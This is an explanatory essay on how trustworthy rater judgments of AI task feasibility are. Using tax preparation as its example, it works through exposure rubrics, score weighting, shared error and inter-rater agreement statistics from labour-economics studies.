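# How Trustworthy Are Expert Judgments of Which Tasks AI Can Perform?

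## What feasibility labels are and how forecasts use them

A feasibility label is a rater's judgment of whether AI can perform a task fully, partly or not at all. The rater may be an AI researcher, a worker in the occupation, a crowd worker or a language model. Economists and international organisations combine thousands of these labels to estimate how much of the workforce AI could affect. In the best-known studies, raters judged written descriptions of work, and nobody first tested whether an AI system could do it.

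### From a tax return to a headline

The usual wording for a task such as preparing a tax return comes from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, skills and abilities. Its public website, O\*NET OnLine, lists twelve tasks for tax preparers. One is to "prepare or assist in preparing simple to complex tax returns" for people and small firms. Others include interviewing clients, explaining tax law and scheduling appointments.

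A rater reads that line and labels it using a rubric, which is a written definition with instructions. In the most influential rubric, from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), the question is roughly whether a language model, alone or with extra software, would at least halve the time the task takes at equal quality. The rater's answer is the label. The rater has seen only the one-line description, not a client or their receipts.

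Labelling every task or occupation by hand is slow, so researchers often have people label some of them and use a model to label the full list. Eloundou and colleagues had people label O\*NET's 2,087 broader "work activities" and a subset of tasks, while GPT-4 labelled every task. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, used far fewer human labels. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 whole occupations, and a statistical classifier estimated the other 632 from nine O\*NET ratings of such things as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The 70 included accountants and tax examiners but not tax preparers, so the figure for tax preparers came from the classifier.

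The next step is arithmetic. An occupation's exposure score is the weighted share of its tasks that carry a label saying AI can do them or speed them up:

score = (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here L is a task's label (1 for yes, 0 for no, and often one half for a partial yes) and w is its weight. Eloundou and colleagues give "core" tasks twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. O\*NET's *Task Statements* defines a core task as one with a relevance rating of at least 67 percent and a mean importance rating of at least 3.0. If eight of the tax preparer's twelve tasks were core, for example, the weights would sum to 20. Changing the label on tax returns from no to yes would then add 2/20, or ten percentage points, which could lift the occupation from 45 to 55 percent.

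Ten points can matter a good deal, because the figures the public sees often count workers in occupations above some threshold, such as half of all tasks. One changed label could move all 90,600 tax preparers in the United States (O\*NET OnLine's figure for 2024) above the threshold. The weights matter too. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) instead weight each task by its estimated share of working time, which seems more accurate for tax preparers, who presumably spend more of the spring on returns than on scheduling appointments.

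Feasibility labels eventually reach the public through headlines such as Discover Magazine's *The Jobs Most Vulnerable to ChatGPT*, which draws on the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. *GPTs are GPTs* defines exposure without distinguishing technology that helps workers from technology that displaces them. The word "vulnerable" in the headline implies displacement without new evidence for it.

According to Mouchel and colleagues, task-based exposure frameworks also inform the work of the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum when they describe which workers and sectors AI may affect. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Exposure Scores* that academic economists had used the 2023 scores to study Danish firms' use of chatbots and British employment, wages and hours. Each study required converting American occupation codes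 to another classification, and the Danish study could include only the occupations with a clean match. Lund and colleagues complain that the scores have spread more widely than the caveats that Eloundou and colleagues attached to them. A wrong label from 2023 can therefore still affect which workers a government ministry considers retraining in 2026.

### Why nobody tests every task

Instead of collecting opinions, researchers could give the tasks to an AI system, but the first obstacle is the number of tasks. The August 2026 release of O\*NET has 18,838 task statements and 1,016 occupation titles. Only 923 of those occupations have their own data, and according to an earlier release, the task statements belong to these 923. Studies report slightly different totals because they use different releases. Eloundou and colleagues had 19,265 tasks, and Mouchel and colleagues had 18,796.

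The database is largely a record of judgment. Workers and occupational experts rate how relevant, important and frequent each task is, and O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports data from such people for 912 occupations. For some other ratings, such as vocational interests, O\*NET's staff now combine machine learning with expert review. Nobody designed the task list to test AI, and its task statements come without input files, correct answers or pass marks.

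Supplying all of that takes a lot of work, as the tax return shows. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) divides filing into collecting the taxpayer's information, entering it into software, and calculating the tax, but tests only the calculation. *TaxLab*, from DAPLab, a computer science laboratory at Columbia University, covers more of the job. Its developers wrote 3,142 executable rules covering 63 tax issues, and an accountant checked each rule against its legal source. They then created 55 fictional taxpayers, whose correct returns the accountant also reviewed. The AI agent receives only some of each taxpayer's facts and must get the rest by questioning a simulated client, who answers only what the agent asks. Both benchmarks are limited to federal returns for individuals, while the O\*NET statement also includes small businesses.

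No research group could repeat that effort 19,000 times, and the answers would become outdated with each new model. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) needed more than 250 industry experts for a little over 1,000 tasks, and it excludes physical industries. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) calls direct study of thousands of tasks "prohibitively costly" and instead uses a smaller set chosen to represent skills that many occupations share. Many benchmarks already exist, but their makers did not design them to sample the work done across the economy. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) had to map 72,342 test items from 43 benchmarks onto O\*NET's occupations to compare the two.

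*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest direct test so far of which tasks AI can perform. It covered 6,648 O\*NET tasks, roughly a third of the list, with up to two examples written for each. Five language models from a pool of 41 attempted every example. People with relevant job experience then gave over 60,000 ratings of the output, using a nine-point scale based on how a manager would receive it. These ratings are much better evidence than an opinion about a one-line task description. But the study still used a feasibility label to choose its tasks, which had to be at least partly text-based and ones where GPT-4 expected a language model to reduce the time needed by at least 10 percent.

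The remaining tasks have only labels, which come from quite different sources. Frey and Osborne relied on AI researchers. In a 2018 study of which work activities suit machine learning, Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock used ratings from crowd workers, whom researchers hire online for small paid jobs. Mertens and colleagues used workers in the occupation, who rated finished output rather than the task statement. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) used a language model to score every O\*NET task from 0 to 100 without seeing the occupation's title, and humans audited 200 randomly chosen statements. Workers' answers need particular care because surveys often ask them something other than whether AI can do a task. Workbank, the survey underlying *JobBench* (2026), asked more than 1,500 workers which of their duties they would like an AI agent to take over, but their preferences are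 not evidence that an agent could do the work.

### Can do, is used, replaces, will do

Readers of this literature regularly confuse four claims. For tax returns, these are that AI can prepare one, that people use AI to prepare them, that AI replaces tax preparers, and that AI will be able to prepare one by 2030. By itself, a feasibility label supports only the first claim, that AI can do the task.

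Use is the easiest of these to mistake for ability. TaxProf Blog's *How AI Can, and Can't, Help With Your Taxes This Year* quotes Laura Saunders of The Wall Street Journal, who wrote that more filers than ever, professionals included, were using AI to help prepare returns. That trend includes people who ask a chatbot about a deduction and then fill in the form themselves. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) notes that a task's appearance in usage records does not show that AI can do it reliably or without supervision. Low recorded use does not show that AI cannot do a task, either. Mouchel and colleagues note that when a task shows little recorded use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, people may be doing it with another model, a specialised product or a company system that Anthropic cannot observe.

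Usage data are not fully independent of the labels. Anthropic's measure of how far Claude has penetrated a task, as Mouchel and colleagues describe it, is zero unless the task has at least 100 recorded uses and a score of at least one half on the 2023 scale. If people used Claude heavily for a task that the 2023 raters had scored below one half, the measure would still be zero. Checking the 2023 labels against this measure is therefore partly circular.

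AI that can do a task will replace workers only if employers find it worth buying, the law allows it, and demand doesn't grow enough to keep the same people busy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment of tax preparers would grow by 5 to 6 percent between 2024 and 2034, faster than the average occupation. That projection may turn out wrong, but it is consistent with labeling return preparation as feasible for AI. Cheaper returns might bring in more clients, and someone still has to interview them and answer their questions.

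A claim about a given year is a forecast, so it requires a view about the pace of progress as well as the present state of the technology. Some researchers ask for forecasts directly, as Katja Grace and colleagues did in a survey of AI researchers published in 2018. Eloundou and colleagues declined to predict any timeline. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) insisted that their 2013 study "wasn't even a prediction" and regretted that people had read it as announcing an employment apocalypse. Yet readers had some grounds for taking it as a forecast, because it had put the horizon at "perhaps a decade or two" and suggested that its probabilities could serve as a rough timeline.

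### Reliability, validity and shared error

Suppose a traveller weighs a suitcase three times at home with a luggage scale and gets 21.8, 22.1 and 22.0 kilograms. The scale is reliable, meaning that repeated measurements give nearly the same answer. At the airport, the desk scale shows 24. The luggage scale has a worn spring and reads two kilograms light, so it is not valid, meaning that its readings do not match the suitcase's actual weight.

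The small scatter among the three readings is random error, and averaging reduces it. The worn spring causes shared error, which means that most measurements or most raters are wrong in the same direction. Fifty more weighings will not reveal it, and neither will borrowing the neighbours' scales if they are the same model and their springs have worn alike.

A line of algebra shows why agreement cannot expose it. Write rater i's score for a task as

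xᵢ = t + b + eᵢ

where t is the true value, b the error common to all raters and eᵢ the rater's own random error. The difference between two raters is xᵢ − xⱼ = eᵢ − eⱼ. The shared error b has dropped out, so raters can agree perfectly and all be wrong by b. If the random errors are independent, the average over n raters has a random part that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while b stays as large as it was.

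The same applies to yes-or-no labels. If each of five raters independently errs on one task in five, a majority vote is wrong on about 6 percent of tasks. With nine raters, the figure falls to about 2 percent. But if the raters all err on the same fifth of the tasks, the vote is wrong on 20 percent, no matter how many raters vote.

Raters who have never worked in a tax office, for example, may picture preparing tax returns as arithmetic on a tidy set of figures, and so label the task too optimistically. Part of the real work is noticing what the client has not mentioned, which is why DAPLab simulates a client. A whole panel could miss this and still agree closely. Raters could also share a pessimistic error, for instance if they all formed their idea of AI from the same outdated chatbot.

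Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They write that their annotators knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, which may have biased their judgments about unfamiliar work. They also caution against treating either the human labels or GPT-4's as the definitive ground truth, meaning the values taken as correct when training a model or checking a forecast. Mouchel and colleagues go further and ask that anyone who uses an exposure score as a measurement argue for its validity rather than assume it.

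## What it means to say that AI can do a task

A label such as "AI can prepare this tax return" cannot be judged right or wrong until it specifies what the AI must do and under what conditions. The AI could be a free chatbot or the strongest model on its most expensive setting. It might have the client's files and a tax program or only a text box, and a firm might have spent a day or a year adapting it. The standard could be a return as good as the average preparer's or one without errors. One correct return may be enough for a demonstration, while a tax office needs hundreds. The label also leaves out whether a preparer checks the result and whether using the AI costs a few cents or more than the preparer's time. It needs a date as well, because a claim that was false in March 2023 may be true now.

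Two raters who agree on every fact about AI can still give opposite labels because they make different assumptions about details the task description leaves out, as experts did in the OECD's studies of test questions. A good rubric specifies those details.

### The E0 to E3 rubric

Eloundou and colleagues ask the rater to imagine a worker of average expertise with a laptop, any tools the task mentions, and OpenAI's most powerful language model. The model handles text only, takes in up to 2,000 words of context, and knows nothing from the past year unless the worker supplies it. The rater then picks one of four labels:

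- **E0, no exposure.** None of the options below would clearly halve the time the task takes at high quality.
- **E1, direct exposure.** The model alone, through an interface such as ChatGPT, can cut the time by at least half at equivalent quality.
- **E2, exposure through added software.** The model alone may not halve the time, but "it is easy to imagine" software built on it that would.
- **E3, exposure through images.** The model plus a system that can view, caption and create images would significantly reduce the time.

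Equivalent quality means a reviewer could not tell whether the worker had help from the model. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50 percent threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and say they chose it because annotators would find it easy to interpret. In their trial labelling, the threshold corresponded closely to whether the model could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. This correspondence is the main reason for treating a label about saved time as a label about ability.

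Raters assign E0 by default when in doubt. A task is E0 if it involves any use of a hand, if the law requires a human to do it, or if it includes a final decision that affects someone's livelihood, such as hiring or grading. It is also E0 if ordinary software already does it and a language model would save no further time, so E0 does not always mean that no machine can do the task. For example, adding up the lines of a tax return would probably be E0 because tax programs have done it for decades.

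Other researchers have dropped the legal rule. *Execution and Evaluation* used a language model to score tasks, with instructions to consider technical feasibility and ignore legality, licensing, accountability and cost. A task reserved by law for a licensed professional is E0 on the 2023 rubric but could score near 100 in that paper.

The 2023 rubric has other gaps. It doesn't include the cost of running the model or building the extra software, or set a success rate the model must reach. It is also inconsistent about the worker, who has average expertise in the introduction but is "experienced" in the definition of E0. The difference matters because AI can usually save a novice more time.

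Eloundou and colleagues turn the labels into three scores for each occupation, counting E3 as E2:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Here E1 and E2 stand for the weighted shares of the occupation's tasks with those labels. If E1 were 20 percent and E2 were 60 percent, α would be 0.2, β 0.5 and ζ 0.8.

The choice of score greatly changes the result. In the first version of the study, from March 2023, the share of US workers in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed, based on human labels, is 2.4 percent with α, 18.6 percent with β and 49.6 percent with ζ. The version published in Science in 2024 gives 1.8 percent of jobs with α and just over 46 percent with ζ. In both versions, the gap comes entirely from tasks that would need additional software or image tools. Tax preparers have a human-rated ζ of 100 percent because raters gave every one of their tasks, even interviewing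 clients, an E1, E2 or E3 label.

### Learnable tasks and lower bars

An older rubric, from *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018), is meant to assess whether a task has the features that let a machine learn it, whether or not any existing product could do it. Crowd workers rated 2,069 work activities against 23 statements, each on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the statements cover features such as whether a machine can read the outputs, how routine the task is, how much data exists and how high the stakes are. An activity's "suitability for machine learning" is the unweighted average of its 23 ratings.

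Averaging lets high ratings on some statements make up for low ratings on others. Moving one statement from one end of the scale to the other changes the average by only 4/23, or about 0.17 points. *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023) objects that only one of the 23 statements covers interaction with people, so it has little effect on the score. That may help explain why concierges share the highest score of any occupation, 3.9, and why morticians and funeral directors score just below them. On the 2023 rubric, by contrast, a single requirement, such as the use of a hand, is enough to rule a task out.

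The score is also hard to read as a yes or a no. Half of all occupations score between 3.40 and 3.50, so the score is more useful for ranking occupations than for determining what AI can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the rubric concerns only technical feasibility, but a low-stakes task scores as more suitable than a high-stakes one. The stakes determine how serious a mistake would be, which is separate from how often the machine makes one.

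*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward. Tasks that need substantial physical presence score zero. Rare or delayed feedback makes a task harder to learn but doesn't rule it out. For tax returns, arithmetic that can be checked would presumably raise the score, while mistakes found only in an audit two years later would lower it.

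Different workers can score highly under these definitions. Suitability for machine learning has almost no correlation with pay (−0.14), whereas exposure on the 2023 rubric tends to rise with wages. Some of that difference must come from changes in the technology, since the earlier rubric predates ChatGPT.

The effect of the time-saving bar is easier to isolate, because researchers can change the bar and keep everything else the same. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had language models rate the activities in British jobs with the bar at 25 percent and at 50 percent. Raising it from 25 to 50 reduced the share of jobs scoring above one half from 29 to 4 percent. The order of workers from least to most exposed hardly changed, with a rank agreement of 0.91. A ministry can therefore use either bar to find out which jobs are most exposed, but its estimate of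 how many workers are exposed will depend mostly on the bar it chooses.

### Credit for software that nobody has built

The half-weight on E2 in the β score has a similar effect. Mouchel and colleagues tested this by varying the weight from 0 to 1 and recounting the exposed workers, using both GPT-4's 2023 labels and their own index. Seven openly available language models produced that index, using an updated rubric and retrieved news and research. One version of the index averages the models equally, and the other weights them to fit recorded use of Claude. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above one half.

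| Weight on E2 and E3 | 2023 labels by GPT-4 | 2026 index, equal weights | 2026 index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Both versions of the newer index count more exposed workers than the 2023 labels do at a weight of 0, but far fewer at a weight of 1. This is because GPT-4 put 41.4 percent of tasks in E2 or E3, while the newer models put only 12 to 24 percent there and mostly used E1 somewhat more often. The weight also affects how closely the fitted index and the 2023 labels agree on the ranking of occupations, with a rank correlation of 0.92 at a weight of one half but only 0.54 at 0.

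Mouchel and colleagues conclude that the weight is "a choice that no data can settle". This seems right about part of the weight but too strong about the rest, because the weight combines three questions: whether the software would halve the time if somebody built it, whether anybody has built it or will by some date, and how much an index should count a gain that workers cannot have yet.

Only the last of these is purely a choice. A developer can build a tool that collects a client's documents and then time preparers with and without it. Whether such tools exist can be checked, and for some of the 2023 examples the answer is already known. The 2023 rubric classed looking up current facts online as an E2 ability. It falls under E1 in the 2026 rubric of Mouchel and colleagues because the ordinary chatbot there browses the web, fills in forms and edits spreadsheets, not because of a value judgment.

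Henseke and colleagues interpret the half-weight as a scenario in which about half of the feasible integrations spread in the near term, a forecast that evidence could prove wrong. They also estimated the weight from data by checking how well direct and software-dependent exposure each predicted whether British workers reported using AI. For their main rater, software-dependent exposure counted about a third as much as direct exposure. But the uncertainty range included one half, and the estimates for other raters ran from slightly below zero to 2.04. Replacing one half with the estimated weights barely improved the predictions.

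So data can help set the weight once an index has a stated purpose, though the existing data are too weak to determine a number. The estimate of a third also describes present use, so a ministry planning courses for 2035 might reasonably want a higher weight. Mouchel and colleagues are right that more evidence about AI would not help set the weight for an index with no stated purpose. Their advice to publish the headline number under several weights is sound in either case.

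### Once or every time

A system that succeeds on one attempt may fail on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters with 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The set has 136 original questions and three close variants of each. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

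The usual score is the chance that a single attempt is right. The stricter one is the chance that four attempts at each of the four versions, 16 in all, are right. For a question that a model got right c times out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. With five correct answers out of six, this is 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of the figures for its four questions. Suppose a model answers three versions perfectly and slips once on the fourth. It has 23 right answers out of 24, which is 96 percent, but its score for the family is 33 percent.

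The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 percent on single attempts and 92.4 percent on the stricter measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2 to 63.0 percent, and Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 68.7 to 18.6 percent. Flash-Lite still got at least one answer right in almost every family, so a rater who had seen it succeed once could sincerely label nearly every family as something it can do. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed all six times, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

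How well a model performs also depends on its reasoning effort setting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3 percent on the strict measure at low effort and 67.6 percent at its highest, where it does much more computing before it answers. A label that names only the model omits which setting was used and how much computing it required.

These failure rates do not apply to ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly. People also made mistakes. Four people tried each original question, and the researchers dropped every question that two or more of them missed. All four were right on only 86 of the 136 that remained. If "can do" means never failing, many human workers cannot do their jobs. It is fairer to compare AI's error rate with that of the people who do the task now, but almost no rubric states that rate.

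### One tax return, four labels

Suppose a tax return takes a preparer 60 minutes: 20 to get the facts from the client, 30 to enter them and calculate the tax, and 10 to check the return. A chatbot that drafts the return from the client's documents cuts the 30 minutes to 5, but the preparer now needs 15 minutes to check it, so the total is 40. Other software that questioned the client in advance could cut the first 20 minutes to 5, for a total of 25. Before any checking, 98 in 100 of the chatbot's drafts are correct. These figures are invented and are the same for every row below.

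| What "AI can do this task" means | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot alone saves at least 25% of the time | 20/60 = 33% | Yes |
| The chatbot alone saves at least 50% (α) | 33% | No |
| The chatbot, or software built on it, saves at least 50% | 35/60 = 58% | One half with β, yes with ζ |
| With nobody checking, 16 returns in a row are correct at least nine times in ten | 0.98¹⁶ = 72% | No |

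The last row assumes that errors are independent. To pass, the chatbot would need to get about 99.3 percent of returns right, a standard that some human preparers would probably not meet.

O\*NET also words the task broadly, as "prepare or assist in preparing" a return, and a chatbot that explains a single deduction has arguably assisted. A rater could say yes on that ground alone and ignore the table.

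A rater can prefer the first row to the second without being wrong, because the bar, the system, the amount of checking and the required success rate are choices. Whoever writes the rubric should make these choices and state them. Once they are fixed, whether AI can do the task is a question of fact. A rater who thinks checking takes 5 minutes when it takes 15, or that the drafts are always correct, is wrong.

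Such mistakes are easy to make because a person's own sense of difficulty can be misleading. Kelly and colleagues compared people and models across 19 kinds of question and found that models tended to be least accurate on the kinds people answered most accurately (a rank correlation of −0.64). People struggled most with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where the models were weak. The researchers had picked the questions to make models fail, so the pattern may be weaker on other questions. Still, a rater who assumes that reading a photographed receipt is easier for AI than applying a chain of tax rules could have it backwards.

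## How far raters agree with one another

If two raters apply the same complete rubric to the same task and give different labels, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers can therefore learn something about the quality of feasibility labels without running an AI system. They can have several people label the same tasks and count how often the labels match. The count is easy to misread, because raters who guess also match some of the time.

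### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of tasks that two raters label the same way. Suppose two raters each say yes to a random tenth of the tasks without reading them. They will both say yes to about 1 percent of the tasks and both say no to about 81 percent, so they will agree on about 82 percent.

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, removes this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

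Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. The chance figure is found by multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding the products, as with the 1 and 81 percent above. Kappa suits two raters who give yes-or-no labels. It is less suited to ordered labels such as "no", "partly" and "yes", because the plain version treats a disagreement between "no" and "yes" as no worse than one between "no" and "partly".

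Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to the exposure score α, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement, and it works with any number of raters, even if different people rate different tasks. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) used the version for ordered labels for both reasons. Its annotators gave exactly the same score on 85.4 percent of 390 double-rated items and came within one point on 96.2 percent. Alpha was 0.75 and 0.83 for the two batches.

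For numerical ratings, such as scores from 0 to 100, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In its simplest form it is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

An ICC can describe a single rater or the average of several, and the ICC for the average is higher whenever the raters agree at all. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human ratings of students' answers had alphas well below 0.5 on several criteria, while the ICCs for the raters' averages ranged from 0.586 to 0.957. A reader who saw only those ICCs would think an individual rater much more reliable than the alphas suggest.

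When one label is rare, percent agreement can be high while chance-corrected agreement is low. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), people judged whether a chatbot had explicitly referred to a relationship with the user. They agreed 95.57 percent of the time, but alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.101. If almost every answer is no, the study needs to find the few yeses, and a low alpha is a fair warning that raters do not find the same ones. Some researchers instead see the low value as a defect of the statistic, since a handful of mismatches can sharply reduce it.

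### Humans and GPT-4 in the 2023 study

The same thing happened in *GPTs are GPTs*. In the first version, Eloundou and colleagues compared human labels with GPT-4's and published the percent agreement and correlation for each of their three scores. They also published the average label from each source, which is enough to work out the agreement expected by chance and the kappa.

| Score | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa | Published correlation |
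|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (E1 only) | 80.8% | 75.2% | 0.23 | 0.223 |
| β (E2 counts half) | 65.6% | 38.9% | 0.44 | 0.591 |
| ζ (E1 and E2) | 82.1% | 49.6% | 0.64 | 0.654 |

Humans labeled 15 percent of tasks as directly exposed, and GPT-4 labeled 14 percent. By chance, both would say yes to 2.1 percent of tasks (0.15 × 0.14) and no to 73.1 percent (0.85 × 0.86), for a total agreement of 75.2 percent. They actually agreed on 80.8 percent, so kappa is (0.808 − 0.752) / (1 − 0.752), or about 0.23. A rater who said no to every task would have matched the human labels 85 percent of the time, more often than GPT-4 did.

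On the broadest score, humans said yes to 47 percent of tasks and GPT-4 to 56 percent. With labels split this evenly, chance alone would produce agreement on about half the tasks, so 82.1 percent is well above chance. The two agreement rates differ by little more than a point, but in one case the raters barely agree more than chance would predict, while in the other they agree fairly well. When two raters give yes-or-no labels and say yes at similar rates, kappa and the correlation should be nearly equal, as they are in the first and last rows.

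Humans and GPT-4 each labelled about one in seven tasks as directly exposed, but these were mostly different tasks. Given those shares, 80.8 percent agreement means that both applied the label to only about 4.9 percent of tasks, which is a third of the tasks that humans had labelled as directly exposed. The similar shares are therefore weak confirmation of the human labels.

Most of this disagreement concerns the line between E1 and E2. Humans and GPT-4 differed on 17.9 percent of tasks over whether the task was exposed at all, and on 34.4 percent when E1 and E2 counted as different labels. On the 16.5 percent that makes up the difference, one gave E1, meaning the chatbot alone could save the time, and the other gave E2, meaning it would need extra software. Those tasks account for most of the 19.2 percent on which they disagreed about direct exposure. On the other 2.7 percent, one gave E1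 and the other E0. The 2023 labels are least reliable when used to count the tasks a plain chatbot could do.

### Who the 2023 raters were

Eloundou and colleagues labelled many of the tasks and activities themselves, including the activities that clearly needed physical work or manual dexterity. Contractors labelled the remaining activities and some of the tasks. These contractors had reviewed output from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for OpenAI's alignment work.

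The human raters mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to when they labelled it. For example, "execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques at a counter and an online merchant who emails order confirmations, and no single label is right for both. GPT-4 saw each task together with its occupation, so some of its disagreement with the human raters must come from their having judged different things. Eloundou and colleagues tried counting a match whenever any available human label agreed with GPT-4's, but agreement hardly changed. They eventually collected extra labels for the task-occupation pairs with the most disagreement.

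They also list three kinds of task on which humans and GPT-4 tended to get "stuck", though they did not study the causes rigorously:

- tasks where several people would have to change their habits before AI could help, such as meetings and negotiations
- tasks where a rule or norm calls for human oversight, judgment or empathy, such as counselling
- tasks that existing technology can already automate, such as making reservations

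All three are mainly disputes about what the label should cover, not about what a language model can do.

Other features of the comparison could have raised or lowered the agreement. Eloundou and colleagues adjusted GPT-4's version of the rubric to bring its answers closer to a set of human labels, which presumably raised it. GPT-4 was itself sensitive to wording: under two versions of the rubric, it gave different answers about direct exposure on 8.9 percent of tasks. Different language models can diverge far more, with agreement as low as 57 percent on identical tasks in a test by Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*

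The published comparison does not measure how well the humans agreed with one another, so a kappa of 0.23 could mean that they disagreed among themselves or that they agreed with one another but not with GPT-4. Both patterns occur. *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a study of Icelandic blog comments, found the second. People agreed closely about which comments expressed sympathy (an alpha of 0.83), but an AI model's kappa against their consensus was only 0.24.

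### What averaging does

Eloundou and colleagues report a high degree of agreement between humans and GPT-4 when the β labels are averaged within each occupation, although GPT-4 tends to score the most exposed occupations lower than humans do. Raters can agree on an occupation's score even if they disagree about its tasks. Suppose one rater says that AI can do the first six of a tax preparer's twelve tasks, and another says it can do the last six. They disagree on every task, but both give the occupation a score of 50 percent.

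Real raters behave more sensibly than that, and averaging their ratings by occupation also improves agreement legitimately, by reducing random errors. An occupation has about 21 tasks on average, enough to shrink independent random errors by a factor of √21, or about 4.6. The real differences between occupations shrink much less, because tasks within an occupation tend to resemble one another. In the human β labels, the standard deviation falls only from 0.37 across tasks to 0.21 across occupations. If tasks had been assigned to occupations at random, it would have fallen to about 0.08.

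Averaging over raters works in the same way. If the ICC for one rater is r, the ICC for the average of k similar raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The audit in *Execution and Evaluation* had four coders independently score the same 200 O\*NET task statements from 0 to 100. They judged whether each task consists of producing something or checking it, not whether AI can do it. Two coders' scores differed by 23.8 points on average, and the coders' own average scores ranged from 55.5 to 74.3. The ICC was 0.482 for a single coder, which implies 0.788 for the average of four.

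These people disagreed that much about what a one-line description meant, even though the question didn't involve AI. Someone rating whether AI can do a task has to interpret the same kind of description and also judge the technology, so there is little reason to expect closer agreement.

Averaging over tasks can help somewhat when a ministry compares whole occupations, but it doesn't help the ministry decide which parts of a tax preparer's training to drop, because that decision depends on the labels for individual tasks.

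### Panels of AI experts

The largest early survey of experts on individual tasks is by Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*. They surveyed 156 academic and industry experts in machine learning, robotics and related fields and collected 4,599 answers. The survey covered 70 occupations, with the five most important tasks of each, which makes about 13 answers per task. Experts said whether technology that existed at the time could automate the task, choosing one of four grades or "unsure":

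1. not automatable today
2. mostly not automatable, with a human doing most of the work
3. mostly automatable, with a human still needed
4. completely automatable today

The survey had 13 answers per task, enough to show in detail how experts differ, but the published results pool the answers to all tasks. They include neither the spread of answers on individual tasks nor an agreement coefficient. The pooled spread doesn't measure agreement, because it would look the same whether experts disagreed about every task or agreed perfectly that some tasks were easy and others impossible. The experts were not very sure of their answers. Their confidence averaged 67.9 and varied widely. Duckworth and colleagues combined the answers into one label per task and trained a model on these labels to score the activities that nobody had rated.

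*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), the study that produced Workbank, the survey of workers' wishes, also had 52 AI experts judge how far current AI agents could automate 844 computer-based tasks. At least two experts rated each task on a five-point scale, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.539. For a related question about how much human involvement a task needs, it was 0.511. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* treats only alphas above 0.8 as good. Shao and colleagues also arranged extra reviews so that the ratings of any task had a standard deviation of at most 1. If the alphas include those reviews, the experts' initial ratings probably agreed less.

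Agreement doesn't necessarily improve when raters can see what an AI system produced. *Working with AI* (2025), which scores occupations using conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, cites an earlier test in which people read chatbot conversations and judged whether the AI had completed the user's task. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.25. Raters who see the output don't have to imagine what AI would do, but they must still decide what the user wanted and what counts as completing the task.

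### AI experts and workers

AI experts, who know the technology, and workers, who know the job, often disagree. Shao and colleagues found that the two groups chose the same one of five levels of human involvement for only 26.9 percent of tasks. Workers chose more involvement than the experts on 47.5 percent, and the experts chose more on the remaining quarter or so.

Not all of this is disagreement about AI. The survey questions were about how much collaboration would be "needed", but Shao and colleagues interpret the workers' answers as the level they desire and the experts' as the level that is feasible. A tax preparer who wants to stay involved and an engineer who thinks an agent could do the work alone may both be right.

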